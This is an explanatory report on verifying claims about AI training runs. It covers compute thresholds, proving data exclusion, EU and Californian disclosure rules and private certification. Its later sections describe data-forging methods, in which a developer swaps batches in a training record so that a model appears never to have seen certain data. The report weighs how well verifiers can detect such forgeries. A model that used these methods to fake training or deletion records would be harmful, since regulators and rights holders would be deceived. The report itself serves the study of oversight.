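# Verifying Training Runs and Proving What a Model Was Not Trained On

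## What does it mean to say that a model was not trained on something?

Verifying AI training means having an outsider check what a developer says about how it made a model: how much computation it used, which data it trained on and which data it left out. A novelist may suspect that a company trained on her books. A government that has agreed with a rival to limit certain systems needs to confirm that the rival is keeping the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the provenance of training data among the properties that outsiders could check today or in the near future. It also judges that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything about them to another party, which is a reason to examine the training instead. The Board's optimism about provenance seems more justified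 for data that a developer says it used than for data that it says it left out.

### How a training run works

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. The program handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The developer then feeds in text in portions called batches. For each batch, the program compares its predictions with the actual text, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This change is called a gradient update. A large run makes thousands or millions of these updates, each starting from the weights left by the previous one, and the process does not produce a list of the text that went in.

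Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Both come from a generator that produces the same apparently random sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the random seed. Someone who has the seed, the data and the code can therefore recreate the starting weights and the order exactly. The final weights will still differ very slightly between runs, because the hardware adds a little noise. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can resume after a failure.

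A single book can be a tiny fraction of a model's training data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 updates, with 491,520 tokens in each batch, and they saved a checkpoint every thousand updates. Compute, the total amount of arithmetic in a run, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, this run took roughly 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so it would fill about a quarter of one of the 18,000 batches.

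### The Prover, the Verifier and the commitment

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to monitor the chips used in large training runs. In this proposal, the Prover is the party that develops the model and wants to show that it followed the rules. The Verifier is the party that checks, such as a regulator overseeing domestic companies or a state checking another state's compliance with a treaty. Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The Verifier therefore needs more than a signed statement from the Prover.

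In many schemes the Prover hands over a training transcript, which consists of the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The Verifier can then replay part of the run by starting from one checkpoint, training on the data that the transcript gives for the next stretch, and checking whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Replaying the whole run takes as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that audited every run this way would have to spend as much on compute as all the developers together.

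A Verifier also needs to know that the Prover did not rewrite the records afterwards. A cryptographic hash function helps with this and takes little compute. It turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two files that share a hash. A Prover commits to its dataset by publishing the hash. If it later produces the dataset, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the files are the same. Until then the data stay private, provided the Prover mixes in a secret random number before hashing so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the data.

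The commitment fixes a file but does not connect it to the model. *ZkAudit*, a scheme described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), adds that connection. The developer commits to a dataset and to the finished weights, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that training on the dataset produced the weights. Such a proof is cryptographic and reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Auditors can then ask questions about the committed data. This still leaves open whether the dataset is authentic. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that it is, so that the Prover cannot have crafted or altered it to suit its purposes, and notes that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. Trusted data sources, outside authentication or some further proof must then establish that the dataset is authentic.

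### Compute, data included, data excluded

Claims about a training run fall into three kinds, and a Prover has a different motive to lie about each. Choi and colleagues describe several of these motives.

A claim about compute might be that a run used no more than 10^25 FLOP. If larger runs attract oversight, the Prover has a reason to understate the total. A claim about data included might be that the model went through an agreed course of safety training. That training costs money, and a Prover could report it without completing it. A claim about data excluded might be that the training data contained nothing about writing software exploits. The Prover would want the Verifier to conclude from this that the model lacks the skill and does not need closer inspection.

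In data subtraction, the Prover declares data that the model did not train on, which makes a claim of inclusion false. Data addition is training on data that the Prover does not declare. It falsifies claims of exclusion, and it can also falsify a claim to have stayed within a compute limit, though that usually takes far more undeclared training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says compute lends itself to checking because it is physical, a large run needs many chips in large data centres, and inspectors can measure it. Doubling the length of a run requires twice the chip time, but adding one novel to the GPT-2 run above would have raised its compute by only about 0.0015 per cent.

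Data can also influence a model before its training run begins. A developer may start from the weights of an earlier model instead of random ones, and the new model then inherits whatever the old one learned. An honest declaration of the latest run's data doesn't cover the data used to train the earlier model, so a claim that the new model was not trained on something has to cover every earlier run, back to the one that started from random weights.

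### Four readings of "not trained on X"

Suppose a developer says that its model was not trained on a certain novel. The web contains the novel's full text, a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, hundreds of reviews, and a plot summary in an encyclopaedia. Whether the statement is true depends on which of these count as the novel.

On the narrowest reading, the claim means that the exact file containing the novel's text was not in the training data. A second edition with corrected spelling, or even the same text with one comma moved, would be a different file with a different hash.

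A more useful reading is that near-copies are absent as well, including other editions, scans with errors and lightly reworded versions. Someone then has to define how close a text must be to count as a near-copy, and developers usually do this by counting shared runs of text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) define a text as a member of a dataset if the two share at least one run of *n* consecutive tokens. Developers choose different lengths. OpenAI checked for overlap with GPT-4's training data using shared strings of 50 characters, while Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. If the run is short, stock phrases make almost any novel a "member" of any large dataset, but if it is long, a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase counts as new text. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single value of *n*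 works well. They built datasets that share no run of the chosen length with a target passage but still teach a model to reproduce it.

The third reading is that the source is absent, meaning that nothing in the training data derives from the novel, directly or indirectly. This excludes the paraphrase, the reviews and the plot summary, since their writers worked from the book or relied on people who had. Few developers who train on the open web could truthfully claim this about a famous novel. For a whole class of material, the corresponding claim is that no data came from a forbidden kind of source, such as collections of exploit code.

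All of these are claims about the data, whereas saying that the content was not learned is a claim about the model. It means that the model cannot recite the book, retell the plot, or name the murderer, regardless of what it was trained on.

| Reading | Full text | Close paraphrase | Reviews | Plot summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact item is absent | breaks the claim | permitted | permitted | permitted |
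| Near-copies are absent | breaks the claim | depends on the threshold | permitted, unless they quote at length | permitted |
| The source is absent | breaks the claim | breaks the claim | breaks the claim | breaks the claim |
| The content was not learned | matters only if the model learned from it | the same | the same | the same |

The first three readings are versions of non-inclusion, the claim that certain data were not used in training. The last is non-learning, the claim that the model did not acquire certain content or abilities from any source. Non-learning is the broader assurance because it covers every source, but neither claim implies the other. A model trained on the novel once, among billions of tokens, might retain nothing that anyone could detect. A model could also identify the murderer without having been trained on the novel, if its training data included a plot summary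 or enough detective stories to make a correct guess possible.

Liu and colleagues measured one such gap. They removed every exact copy of certain 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of the passages word for word. When the filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. The model could complete many of the passages because near-duplicates or shorter fragments remained in the data. Others, such as counting sequences, were predictable enough to continue without having been seen. Fifty tokens is only a sentence or two, so these figures do not apply to whole novels.

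The most useful claim depends on who is asking. A novelist with a copyright complaint cares whether her book was in the training data, and showing that the model remembers little of it may not address her complaint. For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, knowing that one manual was excluded is of little use if the model learned the same steps from forum posts.

### Why exclusion needs a proof in two parts

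To prove the positive claim that a developer used the novel, the novelist needs only one piece of evidence that would be very improbable if the developer had not used it. She can ignore everything else in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) set this standard in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* and describe three ways to meet it: plant special marker data in a text before publishing it, watermark the text, or get the model to reproduce passages from it. They reject ordinary membership inference, which uses statistics on a model's behaviour to guess whether given data were in its training set, because nobody can work out how often the guess would be wrong for a model that never saw the text.

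No single finding can prove the developer's claim that it did not use the novel. A search that finds no trace of the book may have been too weak to detect it. Submitting a dataset without the book is not enough by itself either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) observes that the developer may have trained on a different dataset from the one it submitted. An auditor also cannot settle the question from the weights alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that an auditor cannot even be sure that a given set of weights came from a given set of inputs, because training generally does not produce the same weights twice.

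What would settle the matter can be put in a line or two of set notation. Let U be the data that the Prover actually used, D the data that it declared, and N everything that counts as the novel on the chosen reading. The claim of exclusion is that U and N have no element in common. The Verifier cannot see U, and so has to get there by way of D:

1. U ⊆ D: the declared data are all the data used.
2. D ∩ N = ∅: the novel is not among the declared data.

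Together the two statements imply the claim, and neither is enough alone. Because the subset relation runs one way, a Prover can declare more data than it used without undermining a claim of exclusion. In practice the Verifier should still care about over-declaration because, as Choi and colleagues warn, a Prover can skip some declared data and train on undeclared data instead, so that the amount of training still looks right. This scheme cannot cover claims of non-learning, because there is no set N of documents whose absence would guarantee it.

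*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would lend data to AI developers on condition that they train on nothing else. To confirm that a developer used the trust's data, the trust would hide secret pairs of inputs and responses in the data and later query the model for the responses. It is uncertain whether anyone can build such markers reliably, but even if they work, they would not show that the developer used no other data. A developer could train on its own scraped collection first and on the trust's data afterwards, and the model would still give every secret response. The proposal therefore treats "no other dataset was used" as a separate claim to verify. It also requires the developer to deploy the same model that the Verifier checked, a condition that applies to every verification method.

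Checking that the novel is not in D mostly means searching a list. Once the parties agree on how to read the claim, and the Verifier or a trusted program has access to the declared data, the search is routine for exact copies and manageable for near ones, though tracing everything derived from the book would be far more laborious. Checking that D is complete is much harder, because that claim covers everything that happened during training, including whatever the Prover chose not to record. A Verifier can test a model for signs of data that appear in the transcript, but cannot run that test on documents nobody has disclosed. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) criticise earlier statistical checks for this reason and aim to show that a run contained "no undeclared updates". Sun and Zhang, in *PoT*, likewise combine a proof about the data and algorithm used in training with a proof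 that a particular data point was or was not in that data. The same logic applies to whole runs. Shavit would show that a forbidden run did not take place partly by accounting for the runs that did.

Any method of proving exclusion therefore has to be judged by how it rules out undeclared data, what assumptions it makes, and how small an amount it can detect. A check that would catch an extra tenth of training but miss an extra quarter of a batch might be good enough to enforce a limit on compute, but it would not help the novelist.

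## What evidence do laws and certification schemes accept today?

The main AI laws in force in late 2026 require developers to describe their training data and, for the largest models, to estimate how much compute they used. None requires developers to prove that they left something out of the data. The usefulness of a description as evidence depends on what the Verifier can compare it with.

In self-reporting, the Prover makes a statement that the Verifier does not check, and the only deterrent to lying is the penalty if the truth comes out some other way. In document review, an outsider reads the contracts, logs and policies behind the statement. This can expose gaps and contradictions, but the Prover wrote or chose the documents, and a careful liar can make them consistent. Technical verification compares the statement with evidence the Prover cannot simply write to match it, such as the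 result of replaying part of the training run or a measurement from the chips.

### The EU summary of training data

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Prover here is the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, which the Act calls the "provider". Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, from the first large run to the last fine-tuning.

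For text, the provider ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It names each public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type it used. If it scraped the web itself, it lists the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, the provider only has to say that it used some and whether they are text, images, audio or video. It names private datasets from other suppliers only if the public already knows about them, and it never has to list individual works or give the proportions of the mix.

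Suppose the novelist looks for her book in one of these summaries. If the provider names a public dataset she can download, she can search it, and a match gives her a good lead, though the provider may have used only part of the dataset. If the book came from a small website outside the top 10 per cent, or from paper copies the provider scanned, she has nothing to search. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to. The summary can give her reason to suspect that a provider used her book, but a missing entry doesn't prove that it didn't.

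A "no" in one of the yes/no boxes is the closest a summary comes to a claim of exclusion. A provider that ticks "no" for user data, for example, is claiming that it trained the model on no data from its users. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, collected the summaries available before enforcement began and found that they covered eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Three of the open or European projects had ticked "no" for user data. Maynard points out that nobody outside the companies confirms such answers and that no official register of the summaries exists. The size bands also reveal little, since the top band includes both a small open model with 3 billion weights and several of the most advanced systems.

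The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. According to the Commission's notice accompanying the template, the office will do so "without performing a work-by-work assessment" and without checking whether the provider used specific content. The notice also tells providers to answer accurately and in good faith, and a breach of the duty can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false "no" could therefore lead to a large fine, but the routine check isn't designed to find it. The Commission directs disputes over particular works to mediation and to remedies under EU and national law.

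The summaries are also weak when one model builds on another. A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it used for the modification and names the original model. The original may not have a summary yet, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish one for models on the market before August 2025. Providers of these older models may also leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, if they disclose and justify the gaps.

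### How providers count their own compute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but must provide the evidence.

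The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large run begins. In the notification, the provider gives the total to two significant figures and describes how it arrived at that number.

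One method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds for which they ran, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips averaged half their peak speed, the total is about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 threshold at which the Commission starts to treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. If they averaged 40 per cent, the total is 0.86 × 10^23, which is below the threshold.

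The other method is the rule of thumb from the GPT-2 example, six operations per weight per token. The provider supplies the inputs for both calculations. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report issued by the EU's publications office, suggests comparing the results of different methods as one way to check a declared run. It also discusses whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters, which could help with undeclared runs.

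To check the declared total against a meter in the data centre, an inspector would have to know what each job on the chips was for, because the legal total leaves some jobs out. Providers must count the compute they spent generating private synthetic data, including samples they discarded. If they start from the weights of an earlier model, they must also count the compute that went into those weights. They need not count safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, or the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate.

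Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. An honest provider could therefore estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, and have actually used 1.17 × 10^25. This tolerance is reasonable for a forecast but far too wide for detecting undeclared data. A model with 100 billion weights reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens, and 30 per cent of that is 5 trillion tokens, or about 38 million novels of the length used in the previous section.

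### What the EU has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

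The Office sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with it. The companies had to supply detailed summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Office was seeking missing statements, not testing published ones. Once it requests information, however, a company also risks a fine if its reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

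Mondaq also describes a power to inspect a company's premises and interview people there, but this applies to certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own model. For the models themselves, the article lists requests for information, evaluations, corrective measures and restrictions on availability. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models without relying only on what providers tell it. There, officials can observe how a finished model behaves, but they do not see the training run.

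A false statement of exclusion is therefore more likely to be discovered because someone reports it than through measurement. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool. An engineer who remembers downloading an undeclared collection of books could report it to the Office, which would not learn of it from any form.

### California and Illinois

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to describe their training data on their websites. They must give a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners, and state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information, or purchased or licensed collections. They can give the number of data points as a general range. The descriptions are self-reported, and the statute does not assign any agency to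 check them against the data, so a false claim that the data include no copyrighted material would stand until a lawsuit or leak exposed it.

SB 53, another California law, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), these developers must meet transparency requirements and report incidents. The law also forbids them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million. That ban might cover a false denial that a model had trained on instructions for building weapons, but almost certainly not a false denial that it had trained on a novel, because that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

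Illinois SB 315 will add independent audits starting in 2028. An audit is at least document review, since someone other than the developer examines the evidence. It is technical verification only if the auditor can test the records against the training run itself, which isn't necessary for checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

| Rule | Training compute | What crossing the line triggers | Status in late 2026 |
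|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | more than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | an indication that the duties on documentation, copyright and the public summary apply | in use |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | more than 10^25 FLOP | notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | in force |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 FLOP | transparency and incident reports | in force |
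| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 FLOP, with a lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | reports to the federal government | ended in January 2025 |

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments.

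### Does enforcement rest on self-reporting?

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, judge that enforcement of compute thresholds "rests on self-reporting" because no technical means of verifying training exists. They are proposing their own cryptographic scheme, which gives them a reason to stress the gap. As evidence, they cite only the EU AI Act and the American executive order, which was no longer in effect when they wrote.

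The EU texts support them on the compute figure itself. The provider chooses the method, supplies the inputs and reports the result, and the Commission's guidelines set out no procedure for measuring the compute independently. Under SB 53, a developer also works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP.

The judgement needs qualifying, because two months after the paper appeared, the Commission gained the power to demand the records behind a reported figure and to fine a provider for misleading answers. Officials can now review documents as well as rely on self-report, if they choose to. The power helps much less with an undeclared run. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its provider failed to notify, and can fine the provider for the failure, but it first has to find out that the run took place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*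 warns that enforcement would fail if developers could hide their hardware.

The claim that no technical means exists is also slightly too broad. The Future of Life Institute complained in 2024 that the AI Act relied on trusting providers, and it built a small demonstration of an alternative with the company Mithril Security. A security chip in the server records the code and data used in a training job and ties them to the resulting weights. The demonstration worked only for fine-tuning an existing model on data publicly available online, and no third party had audited it. It shows that, for a small job, a Prover can offer more than a signed form, but it is far from a check that a regulator could require for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

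### Fairly Trained

Private certification can require a stronger claim than the law does. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires a company that offers generative AI to show that all its training data is either supplied under a contract for use in training, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the company. The same rule covers any outside models the company builds on and any models it uses to generate synthetic data.

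This is close to what the novelist needs. If her book is in copyright and no rights holder has licensed it, its text falls outside all four categories, so a true certificate means the developer did not train on it. The developer could still train on an openly licensed plot summary.

The evidence behind Fairly Trained's certification is weaker than the claim it supports. The applicant fills in a short online form, then makes a written submission, which Fairly Trained reviews, sometimes asking for more information. The company must have a robust process for checking the rights to its data and another for recording which data went into each model. Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year. Its published procedure is a document review and doesn't include inspecting the training run, replaying it or testing the weights.

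An honest company could also be wrong. A licence from a record label or picture library counts as consent from the creators it represents, so a developer with complete paperwork can still make a false claim if the licensor never had the rights. The required checks on suppliers should catch some of these cases, but deliberate concealment is harder to detect. The largest companies pay a $500 submission fee and $6,000 a year, which might cover a review of the documents but is far less than the cost of replaying a large training run. A developer that trained on a pirated copy of the novel and kept it out of its records could pass the review and keep its certificate until an employee spoke up or a court ordered the company to open its files.

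## Can the finished weights show which data were left out?

Paperwork can be false, but the weights are the actual product of training, so a Verifier might hope to learn from them which data was used. Suppose the Prover hands over only the finished weights and claims that the novel was not in the training data.

The Verifier can't recover all the training data from the weights, because the weights hold too few bits. The GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues trained has 124 million weights, which at 32 bits each hold about 4 billion bits. Its 8.8 billion training tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000, could take up to 137 billion bits to write down. There are far more possible datasets of that size than possible settings of the weights, so many datasets must lead to the same weights. But almost all of those datasets are gibberish, and the Verifier only needs to know whether an ordinary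 dataset without the novel could have led to the same weights as one with it.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different training data could produce almost the same weights. They were studying machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a trained model, often because the law gives that person a right to erasure. Their technique, called forging, takes the record of a training run and replaces some of the data with other data that would have moved the weights in almost the same way.

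### How a different batch gives the same update

A gradient update depends on a batch only through the average of its examples' gradients, so two batches with different examples produce the same update if their averages are equal.

Take a model with a single weight *w* that predicts y = wx, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(wx − y)². The gradient for one example is (wx − y)x, which at w = 0 is simply −xy. Here are two batches, with each example written as (x, y):

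- {(1, 2), (1, 4)} has gradients −2 and −4, with an average of −3.
- {(3, 1), (1, 3)} has gradients −3 and −3, with an average of −3.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.3 in both cases. The batches share no examples, but someone who sees only the weight change from 0 to 0.3 can't tell which batch caused it. Any other pair of examples whose products xy add up to 6 would have produced the same change.

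The match holds only at w = 0. If the developer used the same batches at w = 0.3, the averages would be −2.7 and −1.5, and the weight would move to 0.57 with the first batch and 0.45 with the second. A forger therefore has to find a new replacement for each update it wants to disguise.

Extra weights make it harder to find a matching batch. Suppose the model is y = wx + c, with c also starting at 0. The gradient for c is −y, so the first batch's gradients average −3 for both weights. The second batch's gradients average −3 for w but −2 for c, so it no longer matches. The batch {(0, 3), (2, 3)} does match on both. Each weight adds a condition the forger must satisfy, and each example in the batch gives the forger more numbers to adjust.

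Because a model can have thousands or billions of weights, forgers usually settle for a near match. They measure the forging error as the straight-line distance, with one dimension per weight, between the next checkpoint in the real run and the weights that the replacement batch would have produced. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme for proving that a developer has deleted data from a model, distinguishes exact forgery, with an error of zero, from approximate forgery, with a small positive error. The forgeries that Thudi and colleagues describe change only the data listed beside the checkpoints and leave every checkpoint, including the finished weights, as it was.

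### Why large batches help the forger

If a developer draws two batches at random from the same source, the average update from each will be close to the average for the whole source, and larger batches will bring it closer. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example and b is the batch size, the chance that a batch's average is more than ε from the source's average is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 10 per cent for batches of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent for batches of 100,000. If both batches' averages are within ε of the source's average, they are within 2ε of each other, so the developer could swap one batch for the other and get nearly the same update.

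Thudi and colleagues use this to derive a theorem about datasets that share no examples. If the forger can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples from the source, then for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger finite dataset that an entirely separate dataset can forge.

Real developers have limited data and limited batches, and the theorem doesn't identify which data they should use. The guarantee also weakens as the run gets longer, because every update has to match. If each update has a guaranteed 99.9 per cent chance of matching, the guaranteed chance that all 18,000 updates of the GPT-2 run match is about one in 66 million. The real chance could be higher, and a developer hiding a single book has to forge only the updates that used it. Still, the theorem is stronger evidence that no general method can recover the data from the weights than that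 a particular developer could fake a particular run.

### The experiments on handwritten digits

Thudi and colleagues tested whether forging works in practice, using LeNet5, an image classifier with about 62,000 weights, and MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digit images. They picked an image to remove and looked at updates whose batches had included it. For each of these updates, they drew random batches from the remaining images, calculated the weights each batch would have produced, and kept the batch whose result was closest to the original.

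With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10^-6 in each of 100 trials. Smaller batches gave errors up to several orders of magnitude larger, as the theory predicts. In a harder test, the replacements could come only from a subset of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the collection, and the error stayed below 10^-4. This test is the closest the experiments come to forging with a separate dataset. The experiments covered only a sample of updates, not a complete run from random weights to finished model.

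A developer that receives a deletion request could use this method to avoid retraining. It would keep the model, replace every batch in the training record that contained the person's data, and present the altered record as proof that it had retrained without that data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the finished weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that a developer deleted data, and that an auditor has to examine the process itself.

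### Forging as a defence against an accusation

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a different use of forging. In its scenario, someone uses a membership inference test to conclude, correctly, that a model was trained on a certain image. The developer responds with a "proof of repudiation", a record of training on the same data without that image that ends at almost the same weights. The record shows that the developer could have made the model without the image, but doesn't prove that it did.

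They tried this with LeNet5 on MNIST and with two larger classifiers, with 1.49 million and 5.75 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour images. The models trained on batches of 100 images, and the program chose each forged batch as the best of 200 candidates. Making a separate forgery for every image would have been slow, so they reused forged batches and let groups of images share a repudiation. In one example, this cut the number of gradient calculations by a factor of 1,667.

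Kong and colleagues ran five membership tests on both the original model and the forged one. They counted a repudiation as valid if the two models were close and the tests reached the same verdicts on both. By this measure, they could repudiate at least 98.8 per cent of the MNIST images and 87.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. Verdicts on disputed images changed most often in one test on the largest model, for 12.4 per cent of the images. Against the two tests designed to make few false accusations, the success rates rose to 99.9 per cent for MNIST and 95.7 per cent for CIFAR-10.

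The method fails for unusual examples, because nothing else in the data changes the weights in the same direction. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier that trains on one example at a time. If all the other examples lie in a plane and the disputed one lies outside it, none of them can reproduce its gradient. If the same holds for text, a developer would find it harder to use the method to deny having trained on a novel in an invented dialect than on a formulaic thriller.

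Kong and colleagues think a repudiation would raise enough reasonable doubt to defeat an accusation in court. Reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal trials, but a novelist suing over copyright would normally bring a civil case, where a common-law court asks which account is more probable. A history that the developer assembled afterwards by searching for substitutes is not very probable. A repudiation is even less useful to a Prover who has to convince a regulator that it excluded something, because it shows only what could have happened and the regulator wants to know what did. The greater danger is that the Prover presents the forged record as the real one.

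### Can a Verifier tell a forgery from hardware noise?

Replaying an honestly recorded update rarely gives exactly the recorded weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Training software often tests several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest, which can change the order from one run to the next. A Verifier therefore has to tolerate some error, so a forgery can pass the check if its error is small enough.

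Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four models, ranging from 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, on census records, handwritten digits, colour pictures and film reviews. They recomputed the updates ten times and recorded the largest deviation, then ran the existing forging methods on the same runs. The results depended on how precisely the computer stored its numbers and on how much of the batch the forger had to replace.

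| Number format | Largest honest error, by model | Forging a whole batch | Forging one example in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10^-8 to 10^-6 | at least 10,000 times the honest error | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| 16-bit (float16) | about 4 × 10^-6 to 7 × 10^-5 | at least 10,000 times | within the same range |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | about 7 × 10^-5 to 6 × 10^-4 | about 100 times | about the same size to 10 times, at its closest |

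When Suliman and colleagues recomputed LeNet on the same type of chip, they measured an error of 10^-8, so even the 10^-6 error that Thudi and colleagues reported would stand out. Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed Verifier can detect the existing attacks.

The Verifier first has to choose an error tolerance, which is difficult. If it sets the limit at 10^-8 after measuring the noise on its own chips, it may reject an honest run from a different type of chip, where Suliman and colleagues found errors of up to 10^-6. Loosening the limit to accept such runs also makes forgery easier. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no error, arguing that the same seed, software and hardware should give identical results. Suliman and colleagues got zero error on the same type of chip after switching off the automatic choice of method, but a Verifier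 often won't have the developer's hardware.

The novelist's case is also one of the easier ones for a forger. GPT-2 reads text in stretches of up to 1,024 tokens, so each batch in Choi and colleagues' run held 480 stretches. Her novel would fill about 127. If the developer shuffled the data, most of those would land in different batches, and the forger would have to replace only one stretch out of 480 in each. The training run would probably also use bfloat16, which is common in large runs. Both conditions favour forging in the table above.

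It would still have to disguise more than a hundred updates. Suliman and colleagues found that the error was small when the model already predicted the example well and much larger when it predicted the example poorly, as it often did early in training. Their largest model was about a twentieth the size of this GPT-2, so we don't yet know how these errors compare in a large language model.

Better methods might shrink the forging error. Suliman and colleagues prove that exact forging is impossible for a standard type of classifier if each batch contains a single example. For larger batches, they show that infinitely many exact replacements can exist if pixels can take any value. They built a replacement for a batch of 32 digits with an error of about 10^-7, on a network with only eight units in its middle layer. But real images allow only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. They conjecture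 that finding a valid replacement under this restriction may be computationally infeasible, but nobody has proved it.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacements are. If examples can vary continuously and the model responds smoothly, the volume of examples that match a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of an example and r is the maximum number of directions in which an example can move without much effect on the gradient. If d − r is 10, reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of 10 billion.

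Dixit and colleagues infer that forgers would have to use strange data, which a Verifier could detect by running statistical tests on the batches. This is less reassuring if the forger searches for examples deliberately instead of drawing them at random. The bound also loosens as batches grow, because each example then has so little influence on the average that almost any replacement will pass.

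These results make forging much less of a practical threat when the Verifier has the checkpoints and the batches. Choi and colleagues restrict forging further by making the Prover fix the order of the data in advance, which leaves less freedom to choose substitutes. But a Verifier who has only the finished weights can't use the comparison with hardware noise, because replaying an update requires knowing its starting weights and its data.

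### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

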